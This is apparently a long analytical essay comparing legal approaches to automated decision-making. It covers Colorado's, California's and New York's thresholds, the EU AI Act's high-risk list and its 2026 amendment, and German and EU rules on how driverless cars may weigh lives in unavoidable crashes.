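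The Colorado General Assembly's current text, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. To meet that standard, the technology's output must be "a non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, and must affect the outcome. The act lists ranking, scoring and recommending among the ways an output can do so. It excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses.

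The second part is open to argument when, for example, a recruiter notices a low score and then rejects an applicant whose CV would have ruled her out anyway. In one sense the score had no effect, but the act lists scoring itself as a way of affecting an outcome, which suggests that an applicant need not prove that the score made the difference. The state's attorney general may settle such questions by rule, using presumptions and examples.

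The act covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. This list is longer than California's, but the act has large gaps. Insurers that fall under a separate state insurance law count as compliant for their insurance business. Most of the act also does not apply to Colorado health-care providers covered by federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions.

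Developers must give the companies that use their tools information about intended uses, training data and known limitations. Those companies must then:

- tell people about the tool before using it, for which a prominent public notice is enough;
- explain an unfavourable decision, and the tool's part in it, in plain language within 30 days;
- tell the person, on request, how to correct wrong personal data; and
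- offer human review of the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". Careful human involvement takes a decision outside the California regulations, whereas in Colorado the company owes it to the person once the rules apply. The right to correction does not extend to "opinions, predictions, scores", so an applicant can correct the employment dates that went into her score but cannot demand a different score.

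Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, companies normally get 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless they committed it knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the state's law department for 2026–27, assuming the work would take two-fifths of a full-time job.

### A recruiter reads a score beside a CV

The recruiter with 500 applications sees beside each CV a score from 0 to 100 that predicts how well the person would do the job. One applicant has ten years' experience in a neighbouring field. The recruiter reads her CV and decides to interview her, then notices that her score is 41 and rejects her.

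In New York, the law probably applies, because the recruiter used the score to overrule a conclusion she had drawn from the CV. If she had seen the score of 41 first and read the CV with it in mind, she would have had no earlier conclusion to overrule, and the employer would have to work out whether the score outweighed every other factor. Whether the employer needs an audit could therefore depend on whether she looked at the score or the CV first.

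California's regulations do not apply if the recruiter understands what a score of 41 predicts, considers it together with the CV and is free to interview the applicant anyway. If nobody told her what the score means, she fails the first condition for human involvement, and the tool counts as replacing her. An employer could therefore stop the regulations from applying by training its recruiter, as long as she also analyses each file and has the authority to decide.

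Colorado law clearly covers this case because the score was more than a trivial factor and changed the outcome. The applicant is entitled to an explanation within 30 days and can ask for human review.

| Wording | Necessary role of the output | Does it cover this rejection? |
|---|---|---|
| California draft, 2023 | Helps a human decide | Yes |
| Colorado act, 2026 | More than a trivial factor, and affects the outcome | Yes |
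| California draft, 2024 | A key factor | Almost certainly |
| New York City rule, 2023 | The only factor, the weightiest, or one that overrules others | Probably, because it overruled the CV |
| California final text, 2025 | Replaces the human | No, if the recruiter understood the score, analysed the file and was free to decide |

The score also contains a value choice, because somebody decided how bad it is to miss a good worker compared with interviewing a poor one. New York's audit reveals more about the tool's design than Colorado's human review does, because it covers the results for all applicants rather than one file. But it compares applicants only by sex and ethnicity. If the tool undervalues everyone who changes career, men and women equally, the audit could find nothing wrong.

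### Would wide wording catch calculators?

Businesses object that a law covering decisions influenced by software could apply to almost any office program. For example, under the wording of California's 2023 draft, a manager who added up her staff's performance ratings in a spreadsheet before deciding on promotions would have been using automated decision-making technology, because computation on personal data helped her decide.

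The agency tried to solve this in its 2024 draft with two examples. The draft covered a company that runs regression analyses on a spreadsheet of data about its best managers, then promotes junior staff who share their characteristics. It did not cover a manager who enters colleagues' ratings in a spreadsheet and calculates each employee's final score, because the spreadsheet only organised judgments that people had already made. The distinction is sensible but imperfect, because someone also has to choose whether the boss's rating counts for more than a colleague's, and that choice can decide who gets promoted.

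The final California text drops both examples. It exempts calculators, databases and spreadsheets, but only if they do not replace human decision-making. Colorado exempts calculators outright, along with spreadsheets that require human analysis and do not use machine learning or large language models. Colorado's approach is easier to apply to a calculator than California's. The regression example is harder to classify under it, because textbooks teach regression both as ordinary statistics and as machine learning.

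These exemptions answer most of the objection about spreadsheets, but not the complaint about cost and uncertainty. 葉 (2026) reports in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* that Colorado's attorney general put forward a low and a high threshold for a "non-de minimis" factor in August 2026. The interim draft rules of October contained a presumption about when a tool materially influences a decision. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked the attorney general to narrow this presumption to the standard in the act, and complained that the state had published no figures on what compliance would cost. It was reasonable to want those figures with the act due to start within three months.

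In a public comment on New York's rule, one writer says that recruiters commonly scan a CV for ten seconds and decide by instinct, and that a skills test at least leaves a reason for the rejection. He gives no evidence for the ten seconds. But a law that puts duties only on decisions involving a machine does make it easier, by comparison, to decide by unaided instinct, which nobody has to audit.

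### How a firm could opt out

Others object, conversely, that narrow wording lets firms opt out of the law. After the CPPA removed the term "AI" from California's regulations, one commenter feared that companies would claim an exemption by calling their algorithms AI. The CPPA disagreed because its definition covers any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decision-making. At the October hearing, the privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay urged Colorado to strengthen its rules.

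How much this should worry us depends on what a firm must do to fall outside the rules. In New York, an employer can do so by lowering the score's official weight from 40% to 30% and raising the weight of experience to 35%. Applicants gain nothing if the recruiters carry on as before. An employer in California must do more: it needs a recruiter who understands the score, analyses the whole file and can overrule the tool. Applicants then get the human attention that defenders of Article 22 want for them, unless the recruiter only appears to do this work. In that case, they lose their rights under the regulations and get little in return, and they will find it very hard to tell from outside that this has happened.

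A firm that uses a score would find Colorado's wording harder to escape. But it could replace the score with a written summary of each CV, because the act exempts tools that only summarise information for a human, provided they produce no inference that materially influences the decision. A language model that describes an applicant as having "limited leadership experience" may be summarising the CV or judging it. The recruiter could easily give that phrase as much weight as she gave the score of 41.

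Wider wording would close some of these loopholes, but there is a trade-off between how many tools a law covers and how much it requires. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes California and Colorado as having "vastly different thresholds". California requires a risk assessment but covers few tools that work alongside a competent human. Colorado covers many such tools but mainly requires notices, explanations and review on request. Colorado's 2024 law would have combined a fairly wide threshold with heavier duties, but the legislature repealed it before it applied to any decision.

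## Third view: examine the uses on a fixed list

Legislators can name in advance the uses that worry them, instead of asking how far a program influenced a particular decision. The EU AI Act does this. A developer whose system has a listed use must meet the Act's main duties before selling it, whatever its customers later do with the results.

### Why write a list?

Credit agencies cannot easily apply the test in the SCHUFA ruling to themselves, because they may not know how strongly lenders draw on their scores. The AI Act instead lists systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit scores. An agency can check whether its system fits that description before writing any code, and the answer will not change when a new bank becomes a customer.

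A list also lets the law act earlier. Whether New York's rule covers a hiring tool depends on how much weight an employer gives its score, so nobody can know whether it covers a product that has no customers yet. Under the AI Act, the developer classifies a system before putting it on the market and, if it is high-risk, must also test and document it first. A fault in a widely sold tool can affect thousands of applicants, so it is worth finding before the tool is used.

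Finally, a closed list spares most AI systems "unnecessary regulatory burdens", even in sensitive areas such as education, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). For example, a school can use AI to plan its timetable without the checks required for a program that marks exams.

All this assumes that the legislators picked the right uses, and that a firm can tell whether its own system has one of them.

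### The four tiers

The top tier consists of the practices banned by Article 5, which now number nine according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. One is social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personality and then treating them badly in ways unrelated or disproportionate to that behaviour. Another is scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases.

The next tier is high-risk systems, which Article 6 defines in two ways. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by an EU product law in Annex I and needs an independent safety assessment. AI in robot-assisted surgery is an example. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, unless it is exempt under the filter for minor or preparatory work. High-risk systems are legal, but their developers must manage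 the risks, check the training data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it.

Article 50 imposes lighter transparency duties. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious. Developers of programs that generate images, sound or text must mark the output as artificial in a form that other software can detect, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. Generators already on the market then had until 2 December to start marking their output. Everything else falls into the bottom tier.

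Because the tier depends on the use, the same software can fall into more than one. One example is a program that infers emotions from faces. An employer that used it to look for bored staff would break the ban on emotion recognition at work, which has exceptions only for medical and safety reasons. A shop that used it to see how customers react to a display would be using a high-risk system, and Article 50 would also require the shop to tell them. A program that sorts written complaints into angry and polite falls outside both rules, because the Act defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data such as faces and voices.

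### The eight areas of Annex III

Annex III lists eight areas and the specific uses within each that are high-risk. The table gives one use from each area. The last column, which is not in the Act, gives a value choice that somebody building or setting up such a system would have to make.

| Area | One listed use | A value choice inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, for example from camera footage | How many innocent people to stop for each wanted person found |
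| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in the electricity supply | How many false alarms to accept to avoid missing a dangerous fault |
| Education and training | Evaluating what students have learned | How many marks a good argument should lose for bad spelling |
| Employment | Filtering job applications | Whether missing a good worker is worse than interviewing a poor one |
| Essential services and benefits | Scoring people's creditworthiness | How many good borrowers to refuse for each bad debt avoided |
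| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence | Whether it is worse to trust false evidence or to discard true evidence |
| Migration, asylum and borders | Helping officials examine asylum applications | Whether it is worse to turn away a refugee or to admit someone with no claim |
| Justice and democracy | Helping judges research and interpret the law | Whether to show a judge the usual reading of a law or every plausible one |

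The list therefore covers some very serious value-laden decisions, but only indirectly. Legislators included asylum applications because mistakes there can ruin lives. Assessing an application also involves weighing one kind of mistake against the other, so the list covers that judgment too, but Annex III contains no guidance on how a developer should make it.

Article 27 makes the moral choice a little more visible. It requires public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using a system. They must identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks to them. The invented lender would have to consider, as a group, the good borrowers it refuses, but it could still decide that refusing 220 of them was acceptable. *The EU AI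 Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027.

A system can also work in one of the eight areas without being high-risk. Pricing life and health insurance is on the list, but pricing home insurance is not. Credit scoring is on the list only when it evaluates "natural persons", meaning people rather than companies, and the European Commission's draft applies this distinction strictly. If a baker guarantees a loan to her own company and the lender's program rates her personally, the draft leaves the program off the list because the company is the main beneficiary. She could still lose her house if the company failed. The rule is easy to apply, but it is hard to see why the baker deserves less protection than someone borrowing for a car.

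### Purpose decides, and a human in the loop does not

The guidelines that settle such details are still a draft, as far as public records show. The Commission was due to publish them by 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, but it released the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. In September its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still described formal adoption as a future step. Neither *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), the Commission's account of a meeting of member states' representatives on 18 November, nor Uuk's newsletter of 24 November mentions a final version. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, says the Commission plans to adopt one by the end of the year. Like other official guidance, even the final text will not be binding.

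According to the draft, the list in Annex III is exhaustive, so a system with an unlisted use cannot be high-risk under Article 6(2), however much harm it might do. For a system with a listed use, the European Commission calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant", apart from the filter. Human involvement "has no effect" on the classification, because adding a person does not change what the system is for.

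This view differs sharply from the first two. In California, a hiring tool falls outside the regulations if a careful recruiter has the power to overrule it. In the EU, the same tool is high-risk whether the recruiter follows its score, questions it or never looks at it. Human oversight is one of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, so it would be strange if a company could avoid those duties by promising to fulfil one of them. A person's role matters only to the filter, where it can help show that the software does minor or preparatory work.

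A developer cannot avoid the rules by dividing its product into parts either. Suppose one program extracts work history from CVs, a second rates skills and a third combines the results into a ranking. The draft treats them as a single system if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. The same applies to AI agents, programs that carry out a series of linked actions, if those actions together serve a listed purpose.

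The promised certainty takes some work to obtain, because the draft's explanation of Annex III runs to more than 140 pages. Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the draft also interprets the product route broadly, so it covers more AI in regulated products than businesses may have assumed. Still, a firm that finds its system among the draft's worked examples has a clearer answer than SCHUFA had before the ruling.

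### Programs that can do almost anything

A test based on purpose is easiest to apply to software with one purpose. A general chatbot can translate a menu, plan a holiday or rank job applicants, and its developer may not have intended any of these uses in particular.

The European Commission proposes to look at everything the developer publishes about a chatbot: instructions, contracts, terms of service, advertising and technical documents. If these present the chatbot as suitable for a wide range of tasks and do not consistently exclude the listed uses, the Commission would treat it as intended for those uses too, and therefore as high-risk, especially where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Any limits would have to appear "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all the materials, so a line in the terms of service forbidding use in hiring would not help a developer whose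 website shows a manager shortlisting candidates with the chatbot.

Two companies could therefore sell equally capable chatbots and have only one count as high-risk, because of what their lawyers and marketing staff wrote. This makes little sense if the aim is to examine value choices, since both chatbots might mark applicants down by the same amount for a career break. It makes more sense as a way of assigning responsibility, because the company that advertises its chatbot for hiring encourages employers to rely on it and profits when they do.

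Suppose a restaurant owner ignores a properly worded exclusion and uses the other chatbot to rank 40 applications for a job as a waiter. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. If her use counts as such a change, she has to test and document a system that she did not build and cannot inspect. The original developer does not have to give her its documentation if it clearly specified that its system was not to become high-risk. Most restaurants would probably not comply. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle whether ordinary use like hers counts as changing the intended purpose.

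The Act also has rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind such chatbots. These rules depend on a model's capability instead of its use. A model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This numerical threshold can also be uncertain. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo objects that few developers can say with confidence whether a model crosses it.

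### What Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for systems with Annex III uses were due to apply. It postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. No developer has yet had to meet the high-risk duties, so there is no evidence of how well they work in practice.

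The legislators' main reason was that companies lacked the tools to comply. A developer that follows an official technical standard is presumed to meet the corresponding duty, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, according to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Many countries also had not yet set up the authorities to supervise the rules.

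Neither side liked the delay. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* calls the package a rollback of safeguards that had not yet begun to apply, and argues that the Commission should have focused on guidance, standards and enforcement. Raposo, writing for Verfassungsblog, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems but also dislikes the postponement, because a developer with no standard to follow in 2026 may still have none in 2027.

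Some systems will escape the duties for longer, because a system already on the market when the duties start has to meet them only if its design then changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that once one unit has been lawfully sold, this exception covers every later unit of the same model. A credit-scoring system first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as its design stayed the same. This gives developers a reason to release products before the deadline. How much the exception matters will depend partly on whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change, since lenders need their scores to keep up with the economy. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

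The amendment also added bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. Selling a system is illegal if it is meant to produce such material, or if it lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical modification. A developer cannot avoid this second test by carefully wording the system's stated purpose. A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. Raposo calls the deepfake ban "a good rule" that closes a real gap.

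For regulated products, the amendment tried to narrow what counts as a safety component. The Act already covered components that perform a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. The amendment excludes software used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, user assistance, performance optimisation or similar functions. But under Article 6(1b), such software still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

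Lifts, for example, are among the products in Annex I. Software that decides which lift answers which call to shorten waiting times optimises performance, so it stays out of the high-risk tier. If a fault in that software could move a lift while its doors were open, the software is a safety component, whatever the manufacturer calls it. The narrowing may therefore be smaller than it looks. The waiting-time software also makes a modest value choice, since serving the busiest floors first makes people on quieter floors wait longer, but the product route doesn't cover such choices unless somebody could get hurt.

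Machinery moved to the part of Annex I that also contains cars, where separate product laws set most of the requirements. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### How a new use gets onto the list

The Commission can add a use to Annex III through a delegated act, without a new law. Under Article 7, the new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as the risk from uses already on the list. In judging that risk, the Commission considers, among other things, what harm has already occurred, how far people depend on the outcome and whether that outcome can be reversed.

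Private housing is a good test of a fixed list, because California and Colorado regulate housing decisions and Annex III does not list the choice of tenants. A program that checks whether would-be tenants can pay may count as credit scoring, but one that ranks them by how quiet and tidy they are likely to be does not. The Commission could probably add the second use, since one of the eight areas is access to essential private services and a home is about as essential as a loan. It would need to show that losing a flat because of such a ranking is as serious as, for example, losing a loan because of a credit score, which does not seem difficult.

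Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An objection from either one stops the change. They can also take the power away from the Commission. To remove a use, the Commission must show that it no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.

The European Commission must review the list every year, but it cannot create a ninth area or a new ban by delegated act. Those changes require ordinary legislation by Parliament and the Council. Under Article 112, the Commission must report by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether Annex III needs new areas.

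### Does a list freeze yesterday's worries?

Legislators can list only the uses they have thought of. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, and Parliament and the Council had to add a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. The eight areas mostly cover settings where governments and companies already judged people with forms, tests and files. None is about companionship, so the list fits less well with chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. The designer of such a chatbot must decide whether to keep a lonely user talking or encourage her to ring her sister. The transparency duties apply to these chatbots, and the ban on harmful manipulation might apply in a bad case. Uuk reports that the Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together companies and civil society groups, discussed AI companions and AI agents in November 2026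 as possible topics for its advice.

Defenders of the list can cite Article 7, the yearly review and the deepfake ban, which took effect less than two and a half years after the Act entered into force. The ban is weaker evidence than its speed suggests, because Parliament and the Council were already amending the Act to simplify it and could add the ban to that text. The same amendment left the uses in Annex III unchanged.

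A better reply is that open-ended wording also causes delay. Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention credit agencies, so it needed no amendment to cover SCHUFA's scores, but it took a complaint, an appeal and more than five years to establish that the article covered them. The Commission could add a use to Annex III in much less time, if it wanted to. A delegated act would also give companies a date from which the rules apply, whereas a court extends a broad rule to a new case after the company has operated for years without knowing that the rule applied.

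The EU can use both methods, since the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force. If a landlord's program rejects tenants by itself, Article 22 can apply even though Annex III does not mention tenants. But neither covers a letting agent who reads each application, gives the program's ranking some weight and then makes up her own mind, because her decision is not solely automated and tenant selection is not on the list. Colorado's new act would cover that decision if the ranking was more than a trivial factor and affected who got the flat.

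## Fourth view: write the moral rule into the law

The GDPR, Colorado's act and the EU AI Act all leave the value choice to whoever builds or uses the system. On the fourth view, some choices are too grave for that, and the legislature should make them openly. Germany has done this for driverless cars in dilemma situations, where the car cannot avoid a crash and its action decides who gets hurt.

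### Why a legislature might want to decide

A human driver in such a crash has a fraction of a second and acts mostly on reflex, while the people who program a driverless car have months to decide what it should do. Their program may also run in thousands of cars. The legal scholar Lando Kirchmair, who has written about the German rules, points out that society now has to make these decisions "in cold blood".

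Carmakers also have a reason to favour their customers. A Mercedes representative, for instance, once announced that the company's self-driving cars would put their owners' safety ahead of pedestrians' safety. Pedestrians have no contract with Mercedes through which they could object, but they can vote. Kirchmair also cites Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires states to take reasonable precautions against deadly risks they know about, and concludes that states may not leave such decisions to companies or car owners.

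One objection is that legislators may not know the right answer either. Before writing its law, Germany asked a group of experts, who agreed on only part of the answer.

### What the Ethics Commission recommended

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed fourteen people to the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, including philosophers, lawyers, an auxiliary bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge, chaired it. The commission's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving Report* (2017) contains twenty rules. Under Rule 5, engineers should keep dilemmas from arising, for example through better brakes, defensive driving or keeping cars to places they can handle.

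If a car cannot avoid a dangerous situation, rule 7 puts human life first. The car must accept damage to animals or property if that prevents injury to a person. The commission knew this could go wrong, because hitting a road tanker might cause an oil spill and other damage might cut off a city's electricity. It kept the simple rule because engineers could implement it and it seemed likely to prevent the most harm in most cases.

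Rule 9 forbids any distinction between possible victims by personal features, and gives age, gender, and physical or mental constitution as examples. Under this rule, a car may not steer towards an old man to spare a girl.

The commission doubted that anyone could write a satisfactory rule for every choice between one life and another. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may still find that the driver was not to blame. The court judges one person in one emergency after the fact, and in rule 8 the commission warned against turning that judgment into an advance instruction for every car. The commission also worried about taking the choice away from the person in the car. In its example, a car on a hillside road comes upon children playing, and a driver could choose to go over the cliff to spare them. If the car is programmed to do this,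 a stranger has decided that the passenger should die, even if the decision is morally correct.

The members had most trouble deciding how the number of victims should count. Rule 9 prohibits offsetting victims against one another but accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The commission compared such programming to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk but will harm a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. On this reasoning, a program could aim for the fewest victims if it reduced the risk to every road user equally.

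The commission then refused to infer that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. But it allowed that a different answer might be right if several people were already in immediate danger and the only question was how many to save. Its members did not reach a consensus on this and recommended further study.

### Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act

Germany turned some of these recommendations into law in 2021 by amending its Road Traffic Act. The federal law website has the current wording in Gesetze im Internet's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), which carries the date of the original act. Section 1e(2) lists the equipment a car needs to drive itself within an approved area without a driver. Under number 2, the car must have an accident-avoidance system that:

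- (a) aims to avoid and reduce damage;
- (b) takes account of the importance of different legal interests if it cannot avoid harming one or another of them, and gives the protection of human life the highest priority; and
- (c) makes no further weighting by personal characteristics if it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another.

Point (b) concerns harm and point (c) concerns endangerment, so the ban on weighing people applies even if nobody can be sure that either person would be hurt.

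The act does not define "personal characteristics". The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), repeats the commission's examples of age, sex, and physical or mental constitution. In it, the government explains that it chose a general rule because rules for individual dilemmas would always have gaps. That is a good reason not to legislate for each dilemma separately, but it does not explain why the act has no rule on the number of people endangered, because "endanger as few people as possible" is just as general as the ban on personal characteristics. The legislature left out both the commission's prohibition on offsetting victims and its qualified approval of programs that reduce the number of injuries.

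To get a German operating permit for a car, a manufacturer must give the Federal Motor Transport Authority a binding declaration that the car meets all the requirements in section 1e(2). If the authority cannot yet test a requirement, the German government considers this declaration sufficient for a transitional period.

The rule on passengers is in a separate regulation, Gesetze im Internet's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022). The regulation is still in force, and the legislature last amended it in May 2026. As Kirchmair quotes it, the rule applies when a car can avoid endangering its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of people outside. In that case, the car must not give protecting those people a lower priority than protecting its occupants. The rule was a response to the Mercedes announcement and is nicknamed the "Mercedes rule".

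### The EU's version

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* governs how fully automated vehicle models are officially certified before sale, a process called type approval. It covers vehicles that drive within a set area, follow a fixed route or park themselves. Germany accepts an EU approval in place of its own permit.

Annex II of the regulation repeats the main German rules. An automated driving system must give the highest priority to protecting human life. If it cannot avoid putting one life or another at risk, it must not apply "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". It must not prioritize protecting people inside the vehicle over protecting people outside it.

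| Choice | Ethics Commission, 2017 | German law | EU type-approval rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person or property | The person first | Human life first | Human life first |
| An old person or a young one | No distinction | No weighting | No weighting |
| A passenger or someone outside | No duty to sacrifice oneself, but no sacrificing of uninvolved people | People outside must not rank lower | People outside must not rank lower |
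| Five people or one | No offsetting, but reducing injuries may be justifiable | No express rule | No express rule |

The passenger rules stop a car from ranking people outside below its passengers, but not from ranking its passengers below people outside. A carmaker could program its cars to put pedestrians' safety ahead of passengers', though such cars might be hard to sell. The Ethics Commission would have objected to a law that required this, because it thought nobody should have a duty to die for others.

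It is also unclear how these rules apply to groups. Suppose a car carries four passengers and can save them only by hitting one pedestrian. A program that always protected the larger group would hit her. Her family could argue that the car had subordinated her to its passengers, and the carmaker could reply that the program had counted all five people equally.

The EU regulation also says that a car's strategy for avoiding collisions should take account of how vulnerable the road users are. Elsewhere it uses "vulnerable road users" for pedestrians and cyclists, which suggests that vulnerability depends on how people travel. But an 80-year-old pedestrian is usually more fragile than a 30-year-old one. A program that gave the older pedestrian more protection for that reason would follow the clause on vulnerability but arguably break the ban on using personal characteristics.

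Manufacturers have had little official help with such questions. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) comments on parts of the regulation paragraph by paragraph for manufacturers and approval authorities, but it offers no guidance on the part of Annex II that contains the bans. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 but left those bans unchanged. It made it possible to approve unlimited numbers of cars that park themselves, where the EU had previously allowed only 1,500 registrations of a type per year. These cars may drive at no more than 30 km/h while parking. They must avoid every collision with anyone or anything in their path, a rule that is feasible at that speed and easier to set than one about who should be hit.

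### Do numbers count?

Suppose a driverless car's brakes fail as it heads towards five people. It can swerve, but it will then hit a woman standing alone. Section 1e bans the car from considering her age, but has no express rule on whether the car may consider how many people it would hit.

Kirchmair regards this as the act's main weakness. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, also want a clear rule and think public authorities, not companies, should write it. Lütge was a member of the Ethics Commission. The three think it plausible that the act follows the commission and the constitutional court in refusing to offset lives, but they say developers and users need a clear statement.

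The act leaves the question out, but a manufacturer still has to install some program, and Kirchmair objects that this leaves the choice to private companies. In 100 crashes like this one, assuming that everyone the car hits dies, cars that stay on course kill 500 people, cars that choose at random kill about 300, and cars that always swerve kill 100. One could argue that point (a) already requires cars to swerve, because swerving reduces harm, but this reading might conflict with the German constitution.

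Article 1(1) of that constitution, the Basic Law, declares human dignity inviolable. Most German legal scholars take this to forbid offsetting one life against another. In the leading case, decided on 15 February 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the armed forces' legal power to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane if the hijackers intended to use it as a weapon. According to the Ethics Commission's summary, the court reasoned that sacrificing innocent people to save other potential victims treats them as mere instruments. The court also rejected the argument that the passengers would soon have died anyway.

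On this view, the number of people on the other side cannot outweigh the claim of the woman standing alone not to be killed. If a statute required every car to swerve, the legislature would have decided in advance that anyone in her position should die for the benefit of others.

Kirchmair thinks the aircraft case is a poor guide to road traffic. Shooting down a plane means deliberately killing the people on board, whereas a car usually has to compare uncertain risks. Road users also share a danger in a way that plane passengers and stadium spectators do not. If road users had to choose a rule without knowing which group they would be in, they would have reason to protect the larger one. Someone equally likely to be any of the six people in our example has a five-in-six chance of dying if the car stays on course and a one-in-six chance if it swerves.

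But this calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to be in the larger group. The Ethics Commission's comparison with vaccination similarly requires that the program reduce everyone's risk equally. A cyclist who nearly always rides alone will seldom be in the larger group. A rule that favours groups makes her less safe in these crashes than choosing at random would, and it makes people who travel together safer. She may still benefit from driverless cars overall if they crash less often than human drivers, but she would benefit more if they also did not steer towards people on their own.

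Kirchmair also suggests that the state's duty to protect life may favour the larger group even if the person in the smaller one is almost certain to die. In that case, the comparison with the aircraft is much harder to dismiss, because the argument can no longer rely on uncertainty about who will be killed. Only the claim that road users share a risk is left to justify a nearly certain death.

European human rights law is less strict than the German constitution, but does not clearly support Kirchmair either. In the *Finogenov* case, about a siege at a Moscow theatre, the European Court of Human Rights accepted the authorities' use of a potentially lethal gas against the hostage-takers, although it also affected the hostages. The decisive factor was that the hostages had a real chance of surviving. Kirchmair concedes that the gas was meant to save the hostages too, whereas swerving does not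 help the woman standing alone. Kirchmair concludes that the Convention arguably neither requires nor forbids a program that saves the larger number. That would leave other European countries freer than Germany to adopt one.

### The Moral Machine

The best-known attempt to find out what the public wants is the Moral Machine, a website whose results Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. More than two million people from over 200 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions on the site. In each one, a driverless car was about to kill one of two groups, and the participant chose which to spare. The groups differed in features such as size, age, sex and social status, so a participant might have to choose between a doctor and a homeless person.

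Three preferences stood out: for people over animals, for larger groups over smaller ones and for the young over the old. German law also puts people before animals, but it has no express rule on favouring larger groups and forbids favouring the young.

There are good reasons not to copy the results into law. The participants were volunteers who had found the website, not a representative sample of any country. They knew for certain who would die, and often what the victims did for a living, while a real car has only camera images and probabilities. A majority in favour of sparing the young also does not show that the old have a weaker right to life, because such rights exist partly to protect people from majorities.

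The website also didn't let participants choose to treat both groups equally. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added that option in a 2020 study, most people wanted cars to ignore features such as age, sex and status. This suggests that the ban on personal characteristics is closer to public opinion than the original results implied.

The preference for saving more people is common in other surveys too, but it depends on how the car or person saves them. In 2020, Awad and other colleagues reported how 70,000 people in 42 countries judged versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. More people approved of diverting the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person than of pushing a man in front of it, although each option kills one and saves five. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who gave the problem its name, was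 trying to explain this difference, so a legislator who cites the trolley problem in favour of counting lives has missed much of its point.

Kirchmair would still give surveys some weight, since people need to accept the cars on their streets. That is reasonable, and surveys might help a legislature choose between rules that its constitution permits. They do not answer the argument from dignity, which concerns what the constitution permits.

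### What a ban on weighing people cannot reach

A program that never estimates anyone's age or sex cannot weigh lives by either, so it satisfies that part of point (c) without anyone examining its other choices. Carmakers give up little by accepting the ban, because a car can avoid people without knowing how old they are.

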